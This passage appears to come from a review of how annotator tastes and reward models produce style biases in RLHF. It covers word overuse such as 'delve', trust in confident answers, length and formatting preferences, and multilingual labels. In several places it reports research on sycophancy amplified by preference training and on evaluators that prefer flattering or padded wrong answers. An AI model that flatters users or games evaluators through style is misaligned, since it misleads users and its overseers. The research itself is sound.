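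Guidelines can also create a language preference directly. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI collected 221,866 comparisons for its chatbot. Annotators chose the better response overall, considering helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness included accuracy, logical consistency and fluency, and an unexpected mix of Chinese and English counted against a response. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise mixed-language text even if the annotators often mix languages themselves.

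Other projects ask annotators for their personal taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to rely only on their own opinions.

Researchers often select crowdworkers by language or country. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labelling errors, used crowdworkers only from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They had up to six minutes for each task and took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, including writing a short explanation. Commercial annotators may work under worse conditions. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) cites reports that AI companies often rely on workers who are underpaid, stressed and short of time.

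Most developers disclose little about these workers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had published about their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve of its 100 indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including the instructions it gave to people who produced data and those people's pay, location and legal protections. The average score on these twelve was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. OpenAI's 8% means it met only one indicator, so it cannot have met the standard for both instructions and working conditions. The index covers all human-made training data and does not separate out preference labels. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) also listed data labour among the areas where most or all developers were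 opaque.

### From choices to labels

Developers can amplify a taste that annotators share by how they process the annotators' choices, before training any model. For example, Hou and colleagues discarded ties. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs, each a list and a paragraph with the same content. They choose the list 36 times, the paragraph 24 times and a tie 40 times. The list wins 56% of the comparisons if developers count each tie as half a win, but 60% if they drop the ties.

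Majority voting has a similar effect. If each of three annotators independently has a 60% chance of choosing the list, the majority chooses it with a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Voting helps when the question has a right answer, but it exaggerates a mild shared preference. Coyne notes that developers could instead keep the share of annotators who chose each response.

### Words that annotators may like

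Vocabulary is a useful test case because annotators can like a word that doesn't improve an answer. Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. Chatbots are the likely cause, since they overuse the word. One theory is that they learned to do so from annotators.

A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The first version had only pretraining, while the second also had instruction tuning and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's, and the rate for the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version used 814 different words significantly more often than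 the first did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

This comparison cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning or safety training. Juzek and Ward consider the other stages unlikely causes, but their main evidence is that nobody has linked those stages to overused words. The word list also contains some noise. For example, "radar" rose steeply because several of the abstracts were about radar.

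They then tested whether people like these words. They scored each word based on how much more the trained version used it, and had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions that contained notorious words such as "delve" and "realm" or fell outside 90 to 110 words. They then paired the highest-scoring remaining version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences.

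The 400 participants, whose average age was 30, came from countries in the Global South, because technology companies often hire annotators there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs. After exclusions, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the suspected words and 47.6% favoured the other.

Juzek and Ward report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, even though 213 people gave about 19 ratings each, all drawn from the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this and gives the same estimate, 0.524, but its z-value of 33.2 comes from comparing the share with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. A difference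 that large would arise by chance roughly one time in eight, which makes this weak evidence of a preference.

The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%): 158 failed attention checks, 18 answered too quickly and 11 completed too few items. The rate is high but not unusual for online work. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* rejected 49.2% of submissions. A more serious concern is that the exclusions removed the participants who rushed. If hurried annotators treat impressive words as a sign of quality, the excluded participants were the most likely to do so. If they clicked at random, including them would only have pulled the result towards 50%. Analysing the excluded ratings separately could show which is true.

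The two versions of an abstract also differed in more than the suspected words. Picking the most extreme of many versions may select for certain sentence structures or turns of phrase. Juzek and Ward matched the lengths and found no clear pattern when they read the pairs, but they don't rule this out. Swapping single words in otherwise identical texts would better isolate the effect of the words.

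The word "nuanced" had an outsized influence on the selection, because a single use adds about 8.3 points to a version's score, while the average gap between paired versions was 5.5. When the higher-scoring version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These participants may therefore have disliked the word whose use rose most in Llama. The pattern could be chance, because the overall average implies that only about eight pairs contained the word, and the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards.

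Their 2024 experiment found a slight preference in the opposite direction. 201 people in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT had written with at least three suspected words to abstracts it had written with none. The 607 ratings that remained favoured the abstracts without the words, but not significantly (p = 0.17). This preference came from the half of the pairs that had "delve" in the first sentence, where about 58% preferred the version without the suspected words. In the other half, about 52% preferred the version with them, which is close to the 2025 figure but well within chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse.

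Participants may also have recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators preferred human text when they could clearly identify it and otherwise tended to favour machine text, though its preference tests had only ten annotators. If the pattern is general, annotators could like a word in 2022 and dislike it in 2025, after it became known as a chatbot habit. An experiment run now would then provide little evidence about why models learned the word.

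### Confident answers

There is better evidence that annotators respond to a confident tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired native English speakers to assess answers from language models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained specific kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt lowered it much less.

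Annotators may not have minded those errors, or may not have noticed them. To find out, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Tone affected whether the crowdworkers believed an answer as well as how much they liked it. They underreported factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

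The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings is harder to interpret, because good answers may sound more confident. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals would lower quality ratings whatever their tone. The researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison of factual errors, so refusals do not affect that result. However, they did the expert checking themselves, and they call it an estimate rather than an unbiased standard.

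In part of the experiment, some answers responded to a different prompt from the one shown. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have influenced their other ratings.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but a more recent study also found that overall verdicts differed from detailed ones. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's comments on ableist language with an AI model's. They agreed with the two about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, while the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the overall preference for the AI's comments to style and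 structure. They did not vary style separately or test for confidence and factual errors, so the study supports only the general point that an overall preference can reflect something other than accuracy.

### Where a taste comes from

A preference in the labels can come from the annotators' backgrounds, the task of comparing answers, or the guidelines, and each source needs a different remedy. Hiring more varied annotators would help with a preference that comes from background, but not with one that all annotators develop when they are short of time.

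The best-known explanation of "delve" that points to annotators' backgrounds is that the word is more common in the English of some of their countries, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward searched collections of several national varieties of English for their 21 suspected words and found that the words weren't especially frequent in any of them. But most of these collections have only about a million words each. In the 2020 biomedical abstracts, "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words. If it is about as rare in everyday English, collections of that size are too small to show a difference between countries.

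The annotators' age may also explain the overused words. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Younger people may have taken them up earlier than others did.

Annotators' backgrounds don't always matter, though. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each everyday scenario by choosing between two actions. Annotators' tendency to favour actions showing a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. The study didn't test style, where the differences could be greater. The native English speakers whom Hosking and colleagues hired also trusted confident answers too much, so this tendency isn't limited to people who learned English as a second language.

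Comparing answers can encourage shortcuts, because the subjects are often unfamiliar to annotators and checking a fact takes much longer than noticing a confident tone or a technical word. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Correcting labels differs from comparing answers, but both tasks give people a similar incentive to save effort.

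*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) combines preference labels with estimates of where annotators were looking. In one example, an annotator compared responses to a question about how to flavour beef patties. They chose a response with an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and their attention concentrated on the remark. Such data could show whether hurried annotators skip the passages they need to check, but it cannot show on its own why a phrase appealed to them.

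Annotation guidelines can be vague. OpenAI, for example, instructed annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves unclear whether to apply company policy, community standards or one's own view. Annotators who read the instructions differently will disagree, and the developer may mistake this for carelessness. More detailed guidelines leave less room for annotators' taste, but they can replace it with the developer's.

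Comparing existing datasets cannot separate these causes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) analyses seven datasets and finds that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. But these groups also differed in their tasks and instructions. Juzek and Ward's two experiments have a similar problem, because both the texts and the participants' countries changed between them.

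An experiment could separate the effects of the task from those of annotators' backgrounds by giving the same pairs of answers to people in several countries and randomly assigning time limits and guidelines within each country. If shorter time limits strengthened the preference for confident answers in every country, that would suggest the task was a cause. If the preference was stronger in one country under every condition, background would be the better explanation, though researchers would still need to separate dialect from age and education. Random assignment would also show interactions, such as a guideline that affects choices only when annotators have time to follow it.

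### Is a shared taste an error?

Even if researchers knew where a taste came from, they could still disagree about whether to remove it. Coyne argues that the decision depends on why annotators' judgements should count, and describes three possibilities. Annotators may be applying the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers could review. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public.

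On the first view, a taste is an error only if the developers don't share it, and they are free to overrule it. If annotators are evidence about facts, their excessive trust in confident answers is an error, because confident wording does not make a claim true. If they are evidence about what a community likes, their taste is part of what the developer wants to measure, and the error would be hiring people whose tastes differ from the community's. The view that annotators have authority is the most demanding, because Coyne requires the developer to consent to be bound by the sample's judgments. He also requires the sample to be random or representative of the population, which rules out a group selected for its agreement with researchers.

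One reason to respect annotators' taste is that some questions have no right answer, so people's preferences are the natural standard for them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, gives the examples of which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Length and layout can also be useful in themselves. A list makes the steps of a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover part of the question that the shorter one missed.

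Removing people's preference for longer, well-structured responses from the labels can also remove information about quality. Hou and colleagues treat this preference as a bias. They grouped pairs of responses by difference in length, then balanced each group so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one. Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs because it is more often complete. If developers balance the group by discarding pairs, they throw away 20 of those 60 correct labels. Length then no longer predicts which response wins, even though the longer response in this example is more often better.

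Juzek and Ward observe that most criticism of words like "delve" comes from the Global North, while many annotators live in the Global South. Treating annotators' word choices as mistakes may impose one group's idea of normal English on another group that has much less power to object.

The main argument for correcting a shared taste is that annotators and users are in different situations. An annotator reads two answers and picks one, while the person who asked the question has to act on the answer and will discover if a confident claim was wrong. Users also see many answers over time, and may tire of a word like "nuanced" that an annotator who sees it once may find apt. A preference pair cannot capture this overuse because it appears only across many answers. So even annotators with the same tastes as users could produce labels that lead to writing both groups dislike.

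Replacing annotators with users would not solve the problem, because users' choices are also an unreliable guide to quality. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals and often favour toxic content. People can also enjoy an answer that misleads them. A better test of a list or a longer answer would be whether it helps readers find what they need faster or make fewer mistakes when they use it.

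Coyne recommends splitting the labelling task into separate dimensions and deciding for each one whose judgement should count. A developer might ask experts about accuracy and a representative sample of users about tone. Separate groups would be important because one person rating several dimensions may still rate them all similarly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an answer's irrelevance affected how annotators judged its factual accuracy. Some researchers go further and model each annotator individually.

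## How evaluators enlarge a preference for style

Suppose annotators choose one style over another in 52.4% of comparisons between answers with equal content. (Juzek and Ward's participants favoured abstracts with more chatbot words at that rate, though the result could be chance.) A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the favoured style a lead of

log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096.

Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of the favoured style by exp(0.096 / β), which is about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and 6.8 at β = 0.05. A policy that started out using both styles equally often would end up using the favoured one 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.05.

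This illustration assumes that the two versions differ only in style, the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and training continues until it reaches the best policy. It also assumes that the scores stay in Bradley-Terry units, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Stopping early would make the shift smaller, while replacing the starting model π₀ with the latest policy after each round, as some developers do, would make it larger. Three such rounds at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 18.

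Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is flattery, but the theorem holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks. Training changes the share of responses with the feature by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses with the feature, and m₀ is the same average over responses without it.

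Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. If every paragraph scores 0.5, while 99 lists in 100 score 0 and the other scores 3, lists score much lower on average. Training at β = 1 makes lists rarer (m₁ is 1.19 and m₀ is 1.65), but training at β = 0.5 makes them more common (m₁ is 5.02 and m₀ is 2.72). So a reward model's average preference doesn't always predict what strong training will do.

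Developers can also have a model write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If the answers are equal in content, a slight preference for one style then affects the choice as much as a strong one. For example, if each of four candidates is equally likely to be a list or a paragraph, a reward model that slightly favours lists will pick one 94% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four is a list.

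### Evaluators compared with people

Even an evaluator that has learned annotators' preferences correctly can therefore give the same verdict every time when the annotators are almost evenly split. An evaluator may also learn preferences that differ from the annotators'. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such differences in five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness.

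The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 English questions for each feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so the three judges for those were the researchers themselves.

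Two measures summarise the results:

skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator and the human majority pick differently

Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. This number includes disagreements with people in both directions, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the models prefer a feature more than people do. On sycophancy, for example, the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs but picked the flattering version somewhat less often than people did.

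The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. The reward models picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people picked it 20.9% of the time, so the reward models had no overall preference on jargon, while people usually avoided it. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 48% of the jargon pairs. The reward models and people actually disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models' choices on jargon were almost useless for predicting people's.

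The strongest preference was for structure, at 89.5%, but people liked structure about as much, so a reward model that favours lists in this test mostly matches readers' preferences. Miscalibration was only around 15%, the lowest of the five.

The judge models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

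The training labels account for some of this. Lists win 65.5% of comparisons in the labels, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.64. That lead is enough for a list to win every comparison between otherwise equal answers, so the rise to 89.5% in the reward models' choices doesn't prove that the models overvalue structure.

Jargon is a different case. The answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time in the labels, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time in the experiment. In ordinary data, more knowledgeable answers may often contain jargon, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the jargon itself. In the experiment, the rewriting kept the content fixed, so people no longer had that reason to choose the answer with jargon.

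Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the Skywork labels as human. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the collection combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. Some of the preferences in it may therefore come from earlier model evaluators.

On average across the five features, a reward model tended to choose responses with more of the feature (correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose responses with less of it (−0.12). Structure was an exception to this pattern.

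To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary pairs when the feature was structure or jargon. This trained the models to score the feature lower. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

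The gain is modest and uneven. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. The changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance, and miscalibration rose for two of them, structure and sycophancy. Such increases are a predictable risk of the method, because the feature always appears in the losing answer. These pairs train a reward model to penalize lists, including lists that readers would find useful.

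### Length

Length was the first style feature to attract much research. Singhal and colleagues, cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets. By 2023 other researchers were proposing ways to reduce the resulting bias in reward models.

Efforts to remove the preference for length seem to have overshot in some cases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance with the shorter correct answers but usually preferred the padded ones to wrong answers. Several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, were more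 likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was padded than when it was short.

Fein and colleagues reduced both errors without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the representations before the scoring layer. The reward models became less sensitive to padding and stayed just as accurate on the concise answers.

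The same five reward models also favoured confidence, as annotators do. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, all five preferred the ones stated without doubt.

Judge models also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* reports that three judges preferred answers padded with filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all of them usually chose the longer one. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an evaluator prefers longer answers, and a preference for complete answers can look like a preference for length if a test doesn't separate the two.

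### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended this research to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and asked evaluators to compare the two versions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of five of the evaluators preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. There were 200 pairs per pattern, and a neutral evaluator would score about 50%.

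| | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr (implicit reward model) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

The results for bold type are the easiest to interpret because removing bold doesn't change the words. Removing a link can remove information, so a preference for links isn't necessarily a preference for style.

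OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to counter several other biases. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists. Correcting some biases can evidently leave others in place or make them worse.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then traced a preference from the labels into a reward model. They started with a dataset of 71,600 pairs, removed every pair that contained bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51.0% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list version always won (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and increasing the share of such pairs to 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding pairs that favored bold type, also at 0.7%, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

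A few added pairs were enough to create a preference, but these pairs were unlike ordinary labels. The two answers differed only in formatting, the formatted one won every time, and no other pairs favored the unformatted answer. Annotators who choose lists 52% of the time give a much weaker signal, and their choices also reflect differences in content. The 57.5% preference for bold type without any bold examples may be inherited from the base model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, though with 200 pairs it is only just distinguishable from chance.

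Policies that the researchers trained on the scores used more formatting. Even the reward model trained without formatted pairs increased bold type and lists in a policy that already used both heavily. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. One round with 20,000 prompts shifted a policy about as far as a fixed batch of 60,000 shifted another, and later rounds pushed it further. The researchers also updated the reference model after each round, so the kind of compounding described above could have contributed.

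Deleting formatted pairs removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A better remedy had the reward model produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This lowered the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench.

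### When the better answer looks plainer

A preference for formatting does the most harm when it leads an evaluator to choose an incorrect answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this by pairing correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists). It compares the correct answer in each style with the incorrect answer in each style, for nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three comparisons (Easy), the styles match in three (Normal), and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three (Hard).

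In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which made the explanation wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong version then raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66.

The best of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024 was right on 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, the last slightly worse than guessing. But SOLAR, an implicit reward model, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it favoured plainer answers.

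In the chat category, at least, the answers in Hard comparisons differ in amount of information as well as style. Concise answers there average 40 tokens and detailed incorrect ones 406, and some readers might accept one small mistake in exchange for ten times as much information. That explanation is weaker in mathematics, where extra detail doesn't make up for a wrong solution and concise answers are about two thirds as long as detailed ones. Yet the top reward model's accuracy on Hard comparisons in mathematics was only 28.4%.

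### English and multilingual labels

Language and style overlap in HelpSteer3-Preference, an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the three English parts, which cover general questions, STEM, and code. The company Translated recruited those for the multilingual part, which covers 13 languages, the largest being Chinese at 30%. Of the annotators for general questions, 57% were in the United States, compared with 6% of the multilingual group, whose largest share, 13%, was in China.

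The guidelines mildly favor English. Annotators had to mark down responses in the wrong language, but a Japanese reply to a Chinese prompt lost four points for clarity while an English reply lost two, because it was "reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". A reward model trained on these labels could learn that English is the safest language to switch to.

The guidelines also favoured readable formatting and, when two answers tied, the shorter one. But the preferred answers were still longer on average in every part of the dataset, by 9% for general questions, 11% for STEM, 19% for code and 4% for the multilingual part.

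Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.3 70B, one on English preference data and the other on multilingual preference data. On RM-Bench, which is in English, the two were almost equally accurate when the right and wrong answers had the same style (85.7% and 85.4%). When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the English-trained model scored 71.1% and the multilingual-trained model 80.0%.

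Most of that difference came from length. When both answers were concise, each reward model was right about 85% of the time. Replacing the concise wrong answer with a detailed one lowered accuracy by 24.8 points for the reward model with English labels and by 6.4 points for the other. When both answers were detailed, adding Markdown to the wrong one lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 4.0 points, respectively.

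Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Llama 3.3 70B. These are the averages per answer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts:

| | Before training | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Bold markers | 5.5 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 |

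Training with labels in which the preferred answer was 9% to 19% longer made a policy's answers more than three times as long. Asked for a folk tune in a text notation for music, this policy added a guide to the notation, software suggestions and tips for composing. The policy trained with multilingual labels wrote a tune and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners may find these extras useful, and that many annotators of general questions may have been beginners in the subjects they judged.

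These policies differ in more than their reward models. The policy with English labels trained for 430 steps and the other for only 90, though at a learning rate two and a half times as high. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, so the second trained mostly on non-English prompts but was tested in English.

Much of the tripling in length may be due to longer training. A third policy was trained with an older Nvidia reward model that was worse at resisting style than the one with English labels, scoring only 48.0% on Hard comparisons. Yet this policy's answers grew by only 18%, and it trained for just 100 steps. It is fairer to compare this policy with the multilingual one, because they had the same learning rate and nearly the same number of steps. The multilingual policy's answers shrank by 2%, which still suggests that the reward model made a difference.

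### Language, annotators or tasks?

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on single parts of the data, which helps to rule out some explanations for the difference in style preference. The last column is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, a rough measure of how much style affects the verdict:

| Labels | Comparisons collected | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
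| Multilingual | 8,063 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 |
| General | 18,638 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 |
| Code | 8,857 | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2 (older, English) | 9,125 | 91.0 | 64.5 | 26.5 |

The STEM part is smaller than the multilingual part, but its difference is three times as large, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. Code has the largest difference, probably in part because the guidelines told annotators to check for sufficient comments. But the general and STEM parts also have large differences and contain no code, so the mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

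HelpSteer2 helps assess two other possible explanations. Its prompts, like the multilingual ones, came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and its annotators also more often called one answer only slightly better. Yet a reward model trained on it was strongly affected by style.

The remaining possible explanations are language and annotators, and this dataset cannot separate them. Translated's annotators may care less about length, or the company's training and quality checks may have discouraged them from rewarding it. The languages themselves may also matter. Some multilingual pairs were presumably decided by whether a response was in the right language, which would have given the reward model something other than style to learn. Character counts are also hard to compare across scripts. An English reply to a Chinese prompt has many more characters than a Chinese reply with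 the same content, and annotators had to mark it down for being in the wrong language. The 4% figure could therefore understate how much they liked longer answers within one language.

The multilingual annotators may have had a strong taste for elaborate answers that did not carry over to an English test. Their labels give some reason to suspect this, since preferred answers in the multilingual part had 77% more bold markers than rejected ones, a larger difference than in any English part. But the policy trained with those labels used slightly less bold type in English. It did use more headings, for which the difference in the labels was even larger (263%).

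Running RM-Bench in Chinese or Korean would show whether style has no effect on the reward model's scores in those languages too. Bilingual annotators at both companies could label the same pairs in English and Korean under one set of guidelines, to separate the effect of language from that of the annotators. If the same annotators' preference for length changed with the language, language would be a cause. If the preference differed between the companies in both languages, recruitment or training would be the more likely cause.

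## What biased scores do to trained models and rankings

Scores that favour elaborate answers can make a policy write longer ones, as the policies trained on HelpSteer3 labels suggest. Biased scores may also affect how well a model works for different groups of users and how high it ranks on a leaderboard. The effect on users is hard to isolate because preference training is only one stage in turning a base model into a chatbot.

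### English dialects before and after fine-tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models at several of these stages. Their main set had two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven billion parameters each), three models trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and four chatbots that had also gone through preference training.

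For dialects, they used transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The models read each transcript up to the point just before the correct guess, then had to name the word. The base models succeeded only about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, with little difference between the three varieties. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

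| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Performance improved for every variety of English, but the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points after all the training. Most of that growth came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference scores were involved. Preference training then produced a significant gain in American English for one Mistral-based chatbot, Zephyr, and no significant changes for the other, Starling. The study is therefore only weak evidence that biased preference scores widen dialect gaps.

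The small gap before fine-tuning may also be misleading, because a model that fails more than nine games in ten can't do much worse on one dialect than another. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play the game and so revealed a weakness that pretraining had already caused. Yang's finding that base models predict African American English less well than mainstream English fits this explanation. The three groups of speakers also played different games, and some of their clues may have been harder.

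Accuracy did not always rise most in American English. Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi-6B, a Chinese model whose chat version had only supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose by 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American English and 2.4 in Nigerian English.

### Other languages and national opinions

The results for other languages were mixed. Ryan and colleagues tested the models in nine languages on two tasks, multiple-choice reading comprehension and finding the part of a passage that answers a question. Reading comprehension improved in most languages and never fell significantly. On the second task, the chatbots Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

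The examples used for supervised fine-tuning probably explain much of this difference. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, although its developers meant to build an English assistant. Zephyr's were 99.9% English. All four chatbots got worse at finding answers in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%, and only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali.

The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with the answers people gave in seven countries. Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and its chat version was 4.5 points closer. The same gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Meta never released the intermediate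 version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can tell which training stage caused these shifts.

### A preference that did not reach the policy

Starling allows a more direct test because its developers released the reward model they used to train it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. They ranked the countries for each question, reversed the ranking for negative questions, and averaged the results.

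Among the 19 countries that also appeared in Gallup polls of American adults, the reward model's ranking closely matched American opinion (rank correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll). Across all 181 countries, the United States came second, behind Morocco. Botswana and Senegal also made the top ten, and Germany ranked below Kenya and Jordan, so the ranking did not simply place Western countries above others.

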